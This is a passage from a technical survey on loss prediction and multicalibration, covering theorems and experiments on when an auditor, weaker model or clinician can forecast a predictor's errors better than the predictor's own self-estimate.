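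The family can be infinite. Gollakota and colleagues consider all proper losses, with values between 0 and 1, that are 1-Lipschitz, meaning that the loss never changes by more than the forecast does. Half of squared loss qualifies. Right-or-wrong scoring does not, because it jumps at 0.5. Given a weak agnostic learner that works whenever some function in F has correlation α, their algorithm produces, with high probability, a predictor for which

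best advantage, under any loss in the family ≤ 16α + 4ε

where ε is a precision that the user picks. The constants come from three steps:

- The advantage is at most twice the multicalibration error over the tests (f − H)H'.
- Each test splits into f × H' and H × H'. The theorem assumes that F includes every H, so both pieces are products of a function in F and some H', and the bound becomes four times the error over such products.
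- About 2/ε basis functions are enough to approximate every H' in the family to within ε, using coefficients whose sizes add up to at most 4. The algorithm makes the error at most α for each basis function, so it is at most 4α + ε for every H', and four times that is 16α + 4ε.

The algorithm is the repair loop from the original work on multicalibration, with one addition. In each round, it multiplies the errors y − p by the basis functions, one at a time, and passes each product to the weak learner.

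The guarantee is weak at practical settings. An advantage can never exceed 1, so the bound is trivial unless α is below 1/16. Setting α = 0.0003 and ε = 0.0004 would lower the bound to 0.0064, the advantage in the original two-group case, but the algorithm might then need 44 million repairs, each after a search through about 5,000 basis functions. These are worst-case counts, and real data may need far fewer, but the theorem is better read as proof that one predictor can work for all these losses than as a practical method for building it.

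### Average loss and case-by-case loss

*Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025) studies a weaker guarantee. It calls a predictor properly calibrated if E[H'(p)(y − p)] is close to zero for every bounded proper loss. By the identity for the residual, that expression is the average loss minus the average self-estimate, so a properly calibrated predictor accurately estimates its average loss for every bounded proper loss. The paper proves that this extends to every bounded loss, proper or not, if the user always takes the best decision given the prediction.

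Proper calibration error is much easier to check than its definition suggests, because every bounded proper loss is a weighted mixture of simple losses that each have one cutoff. It is enough to take each possible cutoff, subtract the sum of the errors above it from the sum of the errors below it, and measure how far the result is from zero. Okoroafor and colleagues show that the largest of these distances is within a factor of 2 of the proper calibration error.

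But a predictor can be right about its average loss and wrong about nearly every case. Okoroafor and colleagues construct a sequence of forecasts that alternate between too low and too high from one prediction value to the next. The typical error is about 0.25, yet the errors on either side of any cutoff almost cancel. An auditor that saw only the predictions could beat the self-estimate here by learning which values are too high and which are too low.

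Full calibration rules out that example but not the general problem. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes two benefits of perfect calibration for a decision maker: "no surprises", meaning the average loss is what the predictions implied, and "no regrets", meaning no other way of using the same predictions would have done better. Both hold in the original two-group case. Suppose a lender loses 1 on each default and 0.5 on each good borrower it turns away. At a predicted repayment probability of 0.7, lending costs 0.3 on average and refusing costs 0.35, so the lender lends to everyone and loses 0.3 per applicant, as expected. A lender that could tell A from B would refuse group B and lose only 0.175 per applicant.

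A loss predictor that sees group membership uses information other than "the same predictions," and calibration guarantees nothing about that information. This is why Gollakota and colleagues describe case-by-case loss prediction as potentially much harder than getting the average right.

### Ranking cases for abstention

Selective classifiers, which decline some cases, depend on case-by-case forecasts. Rabanser and Papernot use the loss-prediction theorem to explain part of the gap between these classifiers and the ideal, which accepts every correct answer before any wrong one. Let a be a classifier's accuracy when it answers everything, and c its coverage, the share of cases it answers. The ideal accuracy is 100% for coverage up to a, and a/c beyond that.

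In the original two-group case, declining group B gave 90% accuracy at half coverage, while declining at random gave 70%. The ideal is 100%, so random ranking falls 30 points short. Poor ranking accounts for 20 of those points and chance for the other 10.

Rabanser and Papernot measured the average gap across all coverage levels for two sizes of Gemma 3, Google's family of open-weight language models.

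| Model and questions | Accuracy | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 56.2% | 0.114 |
| 12 billion parameters, ARC-Challenge | 68.9% | 0.091 |
| 4 billion parameters, MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 59.6% | 0.107 |
| 12 billion parameters, MMLU | 74.5% | 0.082 |

For the smaller model, the gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of MMLU and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. The paper attributes the difference to irreducible noise in the questions. But it sorted the questions by how well people and language models agreed on them, and low agreement can also mean that a question is hard but has a clear answer. A better model could close the part of the gap that comes from such questions.

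The theorem is relevant to the ranking part. Under right-or-wrong scoring, the self-estimate is one minus the classifier's confidence, so ranking cases by confidence is the same as ranking them by self-estimate. If no loss predictor can beat the self-estimate, the ranking should be close to the best possible. Rabanser and Papernot bound the accuracy lost to poor ranking by √(2 × best advantage) at every coverage.

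The bound is false as stated. Suppose the classifier gives 0.69 to group A and 0.71 to group B, with true rates still at 0.9 and 0.5. At half coverage it answers only group B, so its accuracy is 50% when 90% was possible, a loss of 0.4. The best advantage is 0.21² ≈ 0.044, so the bound would limit the loss to 0.30. The proof drops a factor of 1/c.

A corrected version isn't hard to find. The cases the classifier accepts have at least as much total confidence as the cases it should have accepted, because it ranks by confidence. Any accuracy it loses must therefore come from differences between its confidence and its true chance of being right. The average square of those differences is the best advantage, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

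accuracy lost to poor ranking ≤ √(2 × best advantage / c)

or 0.42 in the example. The "best advantage" here is over all possible loss predictors. An auditor restricted to a small class may find no advantage while the ranking is still poor.

Rabanser and Papernot also wrongly treat a large advantage as proof of poor ranking. Suppose the classifier gives 0.99 to group A and 0.8 to group B, and is overconfident about both. A loss predictor then has an advantage of about 0.049, even though the classifier's ranking is already perfect. Rescaling the confidences would remove the advantage without changing which cases the classifier answers.

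Their experiments are more informative than the bound because they include a method that does this kind of rescaling. They trained ResNet-18 image classifiers on 80% of the training data from three datasets and used the other 20% to fit a small network to predict whether each answer would be wrong. They compared ordinary confidence scores with three alternatives: temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant; self-adaptive training, which relabels uncertain examples during training; and an ensemble of five networks.

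On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, the loss predictor's advantage hardly changed during training under any method. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it grew substantially over ordinary and temperature-scaled confidence but stayed flat for self-adaptive training and the ensemble. On photographs of 196 kinds of car, only the ensemble consistently kept it low. Temperature scaling corrects overall overconfidence, so the growth that remained with it probably reflects errors in how examples are ranked by confidence.

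These results measure how much the advantage has changed since the first pass through the training data, not how large it is. An advantage that was there from the start and stayed constant would also produce a flat line, so the experiments don't establish that the ensemble's ranking is close to ideal. The loss predictor also used 512 numbers from the classifier's last internal layer, which contain far more information than the final probabilities.

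## What does an auditor gain from seeing more than the prediction?

Rabanser and Papernot's loss predictor used a classifier's internal layers, but not every auditor has access to those. A hospital that rents a diagnostic model may receive only the final probability, though it may also hold records that the model's makers never saw. Gollakota and colleagues sort loss predictors by the information they receive. Their theorem holds at every level of access, as long as the test functions use the same information as the loss predictors, so an auditor's access determines which calibration failures it can find.

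### Four levels of access

A loss predictor that sees only the prediction makes one forecast for each value of p(x). The self-estimate is one such predictor, and another can beat it only if the strong predictor fails ordinary calibration. Suppose the strong predictor gives everyone 0.9 and the event happens in 70% of cases. The self-estimate is 0.09 but the average loss is 0.25, so an auditor that forecasts 0.25 every time has an advantage of 0.16² = 0.0256 without using any facts about individual cases.

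An auditor that also sees the input can detect failures of multicalibration. Gollakota and colleagues distinguish the case itself, x, from the features recorded about it. For example, a patient is a case, and a chest X-ray is a recorded feature. Work on multicalibration usually treats the two as the same, which hides the possibility that an auditor has recorded different features.

An auditor may see a representation in addition to the input, meaning further numbers that describe the case. An internal representation consists of numbers the predictor computes while producing p(x), such as the activations in a network's last layers. An external representation comes from another source, such as another model or a doctor. When the test functions can also depend on the representation, the condition becomes representation-aware multicalibration.

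The table shows the best advantage a small auditor can achieve in three versions of the two-group case. The predictions and true rates are the same as before, and only the way to tell A from B changes.

| What the auditor sees | Failure it can detect | Group recorded in one input field | Group is the parity of 50 input bits | Group recorded only in the patient's history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Calibration | 0 | 0 | 0 |
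| Prediction and input | Multicalibration | 0.0064 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction, input and internal layers | Representation-aware multicalibration, internal | 0.0064 | 0.0064 | 0 |
| Prediction, input and patient's history | Representation-aware multicalibration, external | 0.0064 | 0 | 0.0064 |

The zeros have different causes. Let Z stand for everything the auditor sees about a case, including the prediction. With unlimited computing power and data, its advantage would be

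E[H'(p)² (E[y | Z] − p)²]

which is the earlier formula for the best advantage, with the event's rate given Z in place of the true rate. If adding something to Z raises this number, the auditor had an information gap. If an auditor falls short of the number because its class of functions is too simple, it has a computational gap. For an auditor that already has the input, the internal layers can only help with a computational gap.

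### Failures that a small auditor can't compute

In the parity column, the input is a string of 50 random bits. Group A contains the strings with an even number of ones, and group B contains those with an odd number. An auditor that reads only 49 of the bits learns nothing about the group, because the last bit is equally likely to make the count even or odd, so its best forecast is still 0.21 for every string.

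Combining many such auditors doesn't help, because each one's output has zero correlation with the parity, and so does any sum of them. Boosting, a popular method that adds up hundreds of shallow decision trees, therefore can't detect the parity. A single tree could compute it by reading all 50 bits, but would need 2⁵⁰ leaves, about a million billion. An ordinary program can compute it by counting the 1s, so the gap depends on the kind of functions the auditor can compute as much as on its size.

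If the auditor also sees a feature from inside the network that is 1 when the count is even and 0 when it is odd, a tree with a single split can tell the groups apart and get the full advantage of 0.0064. A network could easily contain such a feature without using it for this prediction. It may have learned the feature for another task, or its makers may have trained the final layer on data where parity was unrelated to the outcome.

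The radiologists correctly cleared some patients that all eight algorithms had flagged. Because the radiologists saw only the X-rays, this is a human example of a computational gap. The same idea motivates experiments that search a language model's activations for signs that its answer is wrong.

An auditor can also have access to more than the predictor's internal layers for a single case. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) considers tests that try to tell real outcomes from outcomes simulated with the predictor's probabilities. (Gopalan and Hu describe multicalibration as the inability of a class of tests to tell the two apart.) At one level of access, a test can get the prediction for any input, and at the highest level it receives the predictor's code. With either kind of access, a test could change one field in a loan application and check whether the probability moves, which a loss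 predictor can't do if it receives only the activations for a single application.

### Borrowing another model's features

An auditor who can't get useful features from a model's internal layers can take them from a different network. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images and captions into points in a shared space. The researchers ran the classifier under audit on held-out labelled images and marked each answer right or wrong. For each class, they then fitted a linear rule to separate the images the classifier got wrong from those it got right, using the images' CLIP coordinates.

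In one test the classifier sorted photographs of faces into old and young. The researchers had chosen its training images so that most older people were men and most younger people were women. Older women and younger men made up 33% of the dataset but 89% of the images that the linear rules flagged as likely mistakes. The classifier's own confidence picked out these groups less consistently.

Fitting the rules to the classifier's internal layers worked less well, and the resulting scores largely followed the classifier's confidence. Jain and colleagues suggest that a network that fits its training data perfectly may have memorised the few older women in it, so that their internal features would differ from those of older women in new photographs. Access to internal layers therefore does not guarantee useful features, even though a suitable layer solves the parity problem at once.

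The method also found a failure that nobody had planted. The researchers audited a classifier that detects fluid around the lungs. Among the X-rays without fluid, 38% were front-to-back images. Hospitals often use these for patients too ill to stand, and they tend to be less clear. The classifier was wrong on 12.6% of the X-rays without fluid, and 55% of those mistakes were on front-to-back images. Its error rate was therefore about 18% on front-to-back images and 9% on the others. The linear rule flagged 28% of the X-rays, and 60% of those were front-to-back.

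Gollakota and colleagues classify CLIP's features as an external representation, but the gap here is mainly computational. The features are computed from the same pixels the classifier receives, so they contain no new facts about the person in the photograph. But because CLIP was trained on many other pictures, a linear rule can detect "older woman" from its features.

Jain and colleagues also measured which images their rules flagged, but this does not establish an advantage over the self-estimate. In the face experiment, the labelled images used to fit the rules were balanced by age and sex, but the training images were not. A classifier that treats sex as a clue to age could be well calibrated on faces like those in its training set but badly calibrated on the balanced set. The theorem applies to the population the auditor's labelled cases come from, so an auditor can find a failure there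 that the makers could not have seen in their own data.

### Information the predictor never had

In the last column of the table, no function of the input separates the groups. Suppose group A is the patients who have had the disease before, and the input is an X-ray that doesn't show this. No model could improve on 0.7 from the X-ray alone, but a hospital with the patients' histories can get the full advantage from one yes/no field.

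In the parity example, the makers could remove the auditor's advantage by retraining the network, but retraining on X-rays would not help the hospital because the network would still lack the history. The hospital can supply the history itself by adjusting the probability for each group.

A doctor's impression of a patient is harder to record than a medical history, but an auditor can use the doctor's decision as the extra input. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) tried this with the 3,617 patients with gastrointestinal bleeding from their earlier study. That study had compared patients who had identical inputs to the standard risk score, which gives good evidence of an information gap but little evidence about which patients benefit from a doctor's opinion. The 2,893 patients used for fitting in the new study had 669 different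 combinations of the score's nine inputs, and most combinations covered only a handful of people.

The researchers in the new study formed larger groups. They chose a class of models, regression trees at most three levels deep, which received the nine inputs and the risk score. They then looked for groups of patients within which no model in the class had a covariance of more than α with the outcome. These models therefore can't usefully distinguish the outcomes of patients in the same group. The boosting algorithm of Globus-Harris and colleagues sorted the patients into seven groups.

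The researchers then took the 724 remaining patients and measured, within each group, the correlation between the doctor's decision to admit and a bad outcome. A bad outcome meant an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission within 30 days after an initial discharge. The decisions still correlated with outcomes within the groups, except in the highest-risk one, where the doctors had admitted everybody. Such a correlation is a witness in the earlier sense. If a predictor gives everyone in a group the group's average rate of bad outcomes, its errors are the differences between the outcomes and that average, and the doctor's decisions correlate with those errors.

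Alur and colleagues prove how much this can improve the predictions. Take a group and fit a straight line that predicts the outcome from the doctor's decision. Then

squared error of the line + 4 Cov(y, decision)² ≤ squared error of any model in the class + 2α

The proof resembles the one for loss predictors. A fitted line lowers the squared error by the squared covariance divided by the variance of the decision. That variance is at most 1/4, which gives the factor of 4. A model in the class can lower the error by at most twice its own covariance with the outcome, which gives 2α.

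Using the doctors' decisions lowered the mean squared error slightly, from 0.1442 when predicting each group's average to 0.1362. The 95% intervals (0.128 to 0.161 and 0.121 to 0.154) overlap heavily, and the paper concludes that the gain is not significant. But both figures come from the same 724 patients, so a test on the patient-by-patient differences would be more sensitive than comparing the intervals.

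The gain was small partly because the doctors were cautious. They admitted 86% of patients. Based on the published rates, about 49% of admitted patients had a bad outcome, compared with 42% of all patients, so an auditor learns little from knowing that a patient was admitted. Discharges are much more informative, because only about 3% of discharged patients had a bad outcome, but they were rare.

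It may therefore be better to ask the doctor about only some patients. Alur and colleagues evaluated all 2,187 policies that, in each of the seven groups, either admit everyone, discharge everyone or follow the doctor. One policy followed the doctor in only one group and automated 86% of decisions. It admitted 53.6% of the patients who had no bad outcome, while the doctors admitted 77.0%. It admitted 97.4% of the patients who did have a bad outcome, below the 99% that clinical guidelines expect. The researchers chose this policy using the same 724 patients on whom they measured it, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new patients.

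Three-level trees are a low bar, and a richer model might find in the nine inputs what these trees missed. The study can only rule out explanations from within the class. Suppose some yes/no rule in the class fully accounted for the connection between decisions and outcomes in a group. Their covariance would then equal the rule's own covariance with the outcome, multiplied by the difference in admission rates between the patients to whom the rule gives "yes" and "no". This difference is at most 1, so the covariance could not exceed α. (The paper proves a looser limit, √(α/2).)

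Whether a gap counts as informational can also depend on whether the input is taken to be the raw data or the features extracted from it. In another experiment analysed by Alur and colleagues, people looked at photographs of teams that had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each team had succeeded. The algorithm received 33 features extracted from each photograph, such as the number of people. It was right 72.2% of the time, and the best group of human guessers 67.3%. But among photographs that the algorithm scored similarly, the human guesses still helped to predict success. Either the photographs contained useful information that the 33 features left out, or the features retained it but trees of up to five levels could not extract it.

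### Networks that forecast their own loss

Some engineers build the auditor into the network. The loss-prediction module in *Learning Loss for Active Learning* reads several of the main network's middle layers, condenses each to 128 numbers, and combines them into one forecast of the loss. The researchers first trained it to minimise squared error, but the network's losses kept shrinking during training, so the module learned to follow their overall level instead of the differences between images. They then switched to comparing images in pairs, penalising the module unless it gave the image with the higher loss a forecast higher by a fixed margin.

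The paper used these forecasts to choose which images to label next, and compared this method with choosing images at random and choosing those with the highest entropy. In classification, entropy is the network's own estimate of its logarithmic loss. The table shows performance after the last round of labelling.

| Task | Random choice | Highest entropy | Highest forecast loss |
|---|---|---|---|
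| Classifying images (accuracy) | 87.6% | 90.6% | 91.0% |
| Detecting objects (mean average precision) | 71.2% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| Locating body joints (share found) | 78.6% | 79.0% | 80.5% |

The module added least in classification, where the network already had a proper self-estimate. For body joints, the network outputs heatmaps, which the researchers had to convert into something like probabilities before computing an entropy. That entropy correlated with the actual loss at 0.45, compared with 0.68 for the module's forecast. The theorem would suggest this pattern, but the paper doesn't measure an advantage, and a module trained only to rank images doesn't produce forecasts on the scale needed to measure one.

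Gollakota and colleagues point out that in classification, if the loss output of such a network forecasts substantially better than the self-estimate when training ends, the main output is not as good as it could be, because anyone could use the two outputs together to correct the probabilities. A well-trained network's loss output should therefore forecast little better than the self-estimate, which makes it nearly redundant. This argument depends on the loss output having no information that the main output lacks, so it doesn't carry over to the hospital with the patients' histories.

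They defend these designs by arguing that a loss output may still help during training, by revealing complicated regions where multicalibration fails. They compare it to a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fake images and another, the discriminator, is trained to detect them. The discriminator helps improve the fakes during training, even though it should fail to detect them by the end.

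The analogy is loose because the image generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies, whereas the joint objective in *Learning Loss for Active Learning* adds two penalties, neither of which rewards the main output for fixing errors that the module has found. Under this objective, the module can influence the main output only through the layers they share, and in the classification experiment the researchers stopped that influence after 120 of the 200 passes through the data. The module affects the network more directly by selecting images for it to train on later, so an advantage partway through training is useful even if it disappears by the end.

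Gollakota and colleagues also note that a loss output can be useful where no self-estimate exists, as in image segmentation, where a model outlines an object. *Mask Scoring R-CNN* (2019) observed that a segmentation model's confidence applies to the object's category, not the quality of the outline. A model can label a dog with high confidence and still leave the tail out of the outline. The paper therefore added an output that forecasts the overlap between the predicted and correct outlines, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover together.

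The model in *Segment Anything* (2023) has a similar output, an overlap forecast. Its makers alternated between collecting data with the model's help and improving the model with the new data, and Gollakota and colleagues credit the forecast with a key role in this process. According to *Zero-Shot Object-Centric Representation Learning* (2024), people annotated the first 4.3 million outlines, and in the final stage the model produced 1.1 billion by itself. The 2024 paper also used the forecast to filter the model's results, and keeping outlines with a forecast above 0.9 worked best of the three cutoffs it tried.

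Calculating the model's own estimate of the overlap would require probabilities for whole outlines. Separate probabilities for each pixel would not be enough, because mistakes at neighbouring pixels tend to occur together.

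## Does training leave a weaker auditor anything to find?

Gollakota and colleagues argue that a well-trained network's own loss output should be nearly redundant. Their argument also applies to a separate auditor that sees the same inputs. If it held in full, a weaker model could find nothing wrong with a well-trained stronger one unless it had information the stronger one lacked.

### Epistemic efficiency

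Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, gave an informal version of this argument on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI safety. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines a forecaster as epistemically efficient, relative to an observer, if the observer can't predict the direction of its errors. A superintelligent AI may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but a person shouldn't expect to know in advance that its estimate will be 10% too high, because the AI could follow the same reasoning and correct the estimate.

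The article's main comparison is with the prices of heavily traded shares, which are often wrong but rarely in a direction that anyone can reliably predict over a month. Companies, however, can make predictable mistakes. A company's share price often rises when it dismisses its chief executive, because many investors had known for years that keeping the executive was a mistake but couldn't make money by correcting it. Even a widely known error can persist unless some process corrects it, and for a machine learning model that process is training.

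Multicalibration makes the idea precise. Suppose the auditor can bet against the strong predictor by buying or selling tickets that cost p(x) and pay 1 if the event happens. Let c(x, p(x)), between −1 and 1, be the number of tickets it buys on a case, where negative numbers mean sales. Its average profit is E[c(x, p(x)) (y − p(x))], and the multicalibration error is the highest average profit that any betting strategy in class C can earn. In the two-group example, where the true rates are 0.9 in A and 0.5 in B and the prediction is always 0.7, buying in A and selling in B earns 0.2 per case on average.

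A reader's comment below the Arbital article objects that few arguments about AI depend on a system being better than people in every way, since real systems are better in some ways and worse in others. Multicalibration allows for this because it is defined relative to a class of tests. A predictor can make many errors that a network of a million nodes could exploit, even if a network of a thousand nodes could exploit none of them.

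### The loss-minimization theorem

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, turned the informal argument into a theorem. Each node in their networks takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network's size is its number of nodes.

Let the strong predictor be a network of size n whose expected squared loss is within ε of the lowest possible for that size. Let the auditor's tests be all the functions, with values between −1 and 1, that a network of size k can compute from the input and the prediction. Then for any α > 0,

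multicalibration error ≤ √(α + ε)

for every size n except at most (k + 2)/α unlucky ones.

The theorem holds even if the network's predictions are far from the true rates. If a class of models contains the true rates, minimizing the loss finds them, and multicalibration follows trivially. If a simple class doesn't contain them, minimizing the loss may guarantee very little. For example, the best logistic regression model, which passes a weighted sum of the inputs through an S-shaped curve, may not even be calibrated. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues had already proved that there is a multicalibrated predictor only slightly more complex than the groups it is tested on. But another predictor of the same size might have a lower loss and fail the tests, and training would then favour it.

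The proof builds the auditor into the network. Recall that if a test c has correlation b with the errors, replacing p by p + bc lowers the squared loss by at least b². The repaired predictor is also a network. It needs n nodes to compute p, k nodes to compute c, and two more to cut the result off at 0 and 1, because

clip(z) = ReLU(z − ReLU(z − 1))

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Its size is therefore n + k + 2.

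Let OPT(n) be the lowest loss that any network of size n can reach. The original predictor's loss is at most OPT(n) + ε, and the repaired predictor's loss is at least OPT(n + k + 2). The repair saved at least b², so

b² ≤ OPT(n) − OPT(n + k + 2) + ε

If k + 2 extra nodes would lower the best loss by no more than α, then b² is at most α + ε, as the theorem requires.

The remaining step is to count the unlucky sizes, where the extra nodes would lower the best loss by more than α. The best loss stays between 0 and 1, and it never rises with size because a larger network can copy a smaller one and leave the spare nodes unused. Among sizes that leave the same remainder when divided by k + 2, the steps from each size to the next don't overlap, so at most 1/α of them can lower the loss by more than α. There are k + 2 possible remainders, so there are at most (k + 2)/α unlucky sizes in total.

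Suppose a network needs 5,000 nodes to use a certain feature of the input, using it lowers the loss by 0.04, and extra nodes are otherwise useless. With k = 1,000, the unlucky sizes are 3,998 to 4,999. A network with fewer than 3,998 nodes can't use the feature either, but adding 1,002 nodes wouldn't be enough to change that, so no auditor of size 1,000 can exploit this.

### How many sizes are unlucky?

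For an auditor of 1,000 nodes, a multicalibration error of 0.01 and perfect training (ε = 0), α is 0.0001 and the theorem excludes up to about 10 million sizes. That is at most about 1% of the sizes up to a billion, so the guarantee very probably holds for a size drawn at random from that range. For an error of 0.001, the theorem may exclude up to about a billion sizes, so it guarantees nothing in that range.

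The real number of unlucky sizes is probably much lower. A single node can output any constant, so the best loss can fall by at most 0.25 from size 1 upwards, which lowers the limit to 2.5 million. A smooth decline would lower it much further. For example, if the best loss at size n exceeded its eventual minimum by 0.2 × n^(−0.1), every size above about 66,000 would be lucky.

The same proof limits how well a small auditor can forecast the loss. The general theorem on loss prediction turns a multicalibration error of 0.01 into a maximum advantage of 0.02, which is not much of a restriction when the advantage in the two-group case was only 0.0064. We get a better limit by letting the repair add the best multiple of c, which lowers the loss by b²/E[c²]. Write Δ for the right-hand side of the inequality for b², so that b² ≤ Δ E[c²]. An auditor whose correction to the self-estimate is d uses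 the test c = d H'(p), and H'(p) is never larger than 1 in size. Therefore

advantage = 2b − E[d²] ≤ 2√(Δ E[d²]) − E[d²] ≤ Δ

An auditor's advantage can't exceed the amount by which k + 2 more nodes could lower the strong predictor's loss. With a lucky size and perfect training, that is at most 0.0001. An auditor would need about 5,400 fresh outcomes to demonstrate such an advantage in a case like the two-group one. (The argument assumes that k nodes can compute the test, including the multiplication by H'(p), which these networks can only approximate.)

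A better proof might exclude fewer sizes, but it would have to use some special property of neural networks. Błasiok and colleagues show this with juntas, which are functions that depend on only some of the input bits. If size means the number of those bits, the same argument gives at most k/α unlucky sizes for tests that use the input but not the prediction.

Suppose the input is m random bits, with m odd, and the outcome is their majority value. A predictor that reads all but k of the bits has no information about the rest. If k is also odd, the majority of the unread bits correlates with the predictor's errors by more than (1/π)√(k/m), so an auditor that reads only those k bits has a witness. For k = 1,001 and an error of 0.01, m can be as large as about 1.01 million, and nearly every size below that is unlucky. The upper limit is 10 million, so the proof overcounts by at most a factor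 of ten for juntas.

A neural network can compute the outcome in this example with two nodes. If the bits are coded as +1 and −1 and s is their sum, the outcome is exactly clip((s + 1)/2). It is therefore unknown whether neural networks ever have as many unlucky sizes as the theorem allows.

Training can avoid unlucky sizes altogether by charging for nodes. If it chooses the size and the weights together to minimize

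loss + αn/(k + 2)

then k + 2 extra nodes cost α, and a network that stops growing has shown that they would not lower the loss by more than α + ε. The multicalibration error is then at most √(α + ε), with no exceptions, and a network of at most (k + 2)/α nodes is enough. Błasiok and colleagues point out that large models cost more to run, so a developer may have a commercial reason to add such a charge anyway.

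### What the theorem doesn't cover

The guarantee of 0.01 requires a loss within about 0.0001 of the lowest that a network of that size can reach, which nobody knows in practice. The theorem also doesn't show that gradient descent, the usual training method, gets that close. On Tiegel's data, an extreme example, a large enough network could predict the labels well, but no efficient training method would find that network, for the same reason that no efficient auditor would find the error.

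The theorem also concerns the expected loss over a whole population, whereas training uses a finite sample. If every network of a given size had nearly the same loss on the sample as in the population, the proof would also apply to the sample loss. Błasiok and colleagues don't assume this, because the known bounds on that difference are too loose to explain how well real networks do on new data. They suggest the theorem fits best when a model is trained on each example only once, as most large language models are.

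The guarantee is weaker for small groups. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a multicalibration error of 0.01 allows its predictions to be off by 0.5 on average. Using the best multiple of c in the repair tightens this bound to 0.01/√0.02, or about 0.07. The theorem gives no guarantee for groups that the input doesn't identify. Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that fairness "comes for free" when a developer minimizes the loss.

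### Audits of trained predictors

Gollakota and colleagues tested the link between loss prediction and multicalibration on two public datasets. Credit Default covers 30,000 credit card clients, some of whom failed to pay, and Bank Marketing covers about 45,000 people to whom a bank tried to sell a term deposit. They trained six kinds of predictor on each dataset: naive Bayes, support vector machines, decision trees, random forests, logistic regression and small neural networks. As auditors, they used a decision tree, boosted trees, support vector regression and a neural network, each of which forecast the squared loss from the input and the prediction.

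All four kinds of auditor had a larger advantage when the predictor's calibration error in its worst-calibrated subgroup was higher. The subgroups, 13 for one dataset and 15 for the other, were defined by features such as occupation, education and gender. Naive Bayes, support vector machines and single decision trees gave the auditors a clear advantage, which was larger in the subgroups with worse calibration. Logistic regression, random forests and neural networks gave them almost none, even within subgroups.

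This fits the theory, but it is weaker evidence about multicalibration than it looks. The three predictors that the auditors beat were badly calibrated overall, so an auditor given only the prediction might have beaten them too, and the experiment didn't include one. The result for neural networks is more striking. The loss-minimization theorem covers only auditors small enough that adding them to the network would barely improve it, but here an auditor about as large as the predictor, also with three hidden layers, found almost nothing.

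The experiment followed a much larger study, *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024), which ran correction algorithms more than 40,000 times on over 1,000 models trained on tabular data. The study compared the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues with a newer one that treats the problem as a two-player game, and with isotonic regression, which ignores groups and only rescales the predictions with an increasing step function. The table gives the worst subgroup's calibration error on a US survey of medical spending, using each algorithm's best settings.

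| Model | No correction | Hébert-Johnson algorithm | Two-player algorithm | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.084 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.097 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.186 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.218 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |

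None of the corrections significantly improved the first three models. The paper concludes that models calibrated without correction also tend to be multicalibrated, while the others benefit from correction.

The second conclusion needs care because the Hébert-Johnson algorithm seems to have replaced the bad models with something close to a constant rather than repairing them. It reached 0.104 from every starting model, always with an accuracy of 83.5%. The experiments included settings that used all the training data for the correction and left none for the original model, and the identical results suggest that the search picked one of these. Only about 17% of the cases in this dataset are positive, so a model that always answered "no" would be right about 83% of the time.

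Correcting the better models lowered the worst error by at most 0.01 on Credit Default, Bank Marketing and a census income dataset, but by 0.03 to 0.07 on mortgage applications.

These results don't test the loss-minimization theorem directly. Hansen and colleagues checked 10 to 20 named groups per dataset, while the theorem covers every test that a network of size k can compute. The theorem also doesn't apply to logistic regression, because adding a correction to a logistic regression model usually produces a model that isn't a logistic regression. Logistic regression does well on named groups for a simpler reason. At minimum training loss, its errors have zero correlation with every input feature, so if group membership is a feature, its training errors average to zero in that group.

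On images and text, by contrast, correction improved the worst group's error in five of six experiments. The largest improvement was for a vision model that detects cancer in tissue images, where the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. Finite data may explain why correction helped these networks, even though they were far larger than the ones for tabular data and the theorem might lead us to expect less room for correction. Large networks usually fit their training examples so closely that those examples contain no violations to correct, and the errors appear only on new cases. An auditor therefore needs labelled cases that the strong predictor never trained on. When Hansen and colleagues reused the training data on Credit Default, the worst error after correction was 0.05 to 0.1 higher for many models.

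### A more accurate model can have larger group errors

Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, simulated an outcome that depended on five continuous variables and two yes/no group labels, partly through curves and interactions that a linear model can't represent. A random forest often had a lower squared error than a linear model, but it could have a larger average error within the groups. As with logistic regression, fitting the linear model forces its training errors to average to zero in any group that has its own label. When Ye and Li left the labels out, the linear model's group errors grew.

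This doesn't contradict the loss-minimization theorem, because a random forest with a consistent error in some group hasn't reached the lowest loss available. Adding a constant to its predictions for that group would lower its loss. So an auditor can't infer from a model's high accuracy that its remaining errors are hard to predict. A much simpler model that is less accurate overall may show where they are.

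Ye and Li also find that a correction algorithm should stop early, because later repairs increasingly fit chance patterns in the finite sample and the error on new cases starts to rise.

### Correction in industrial use

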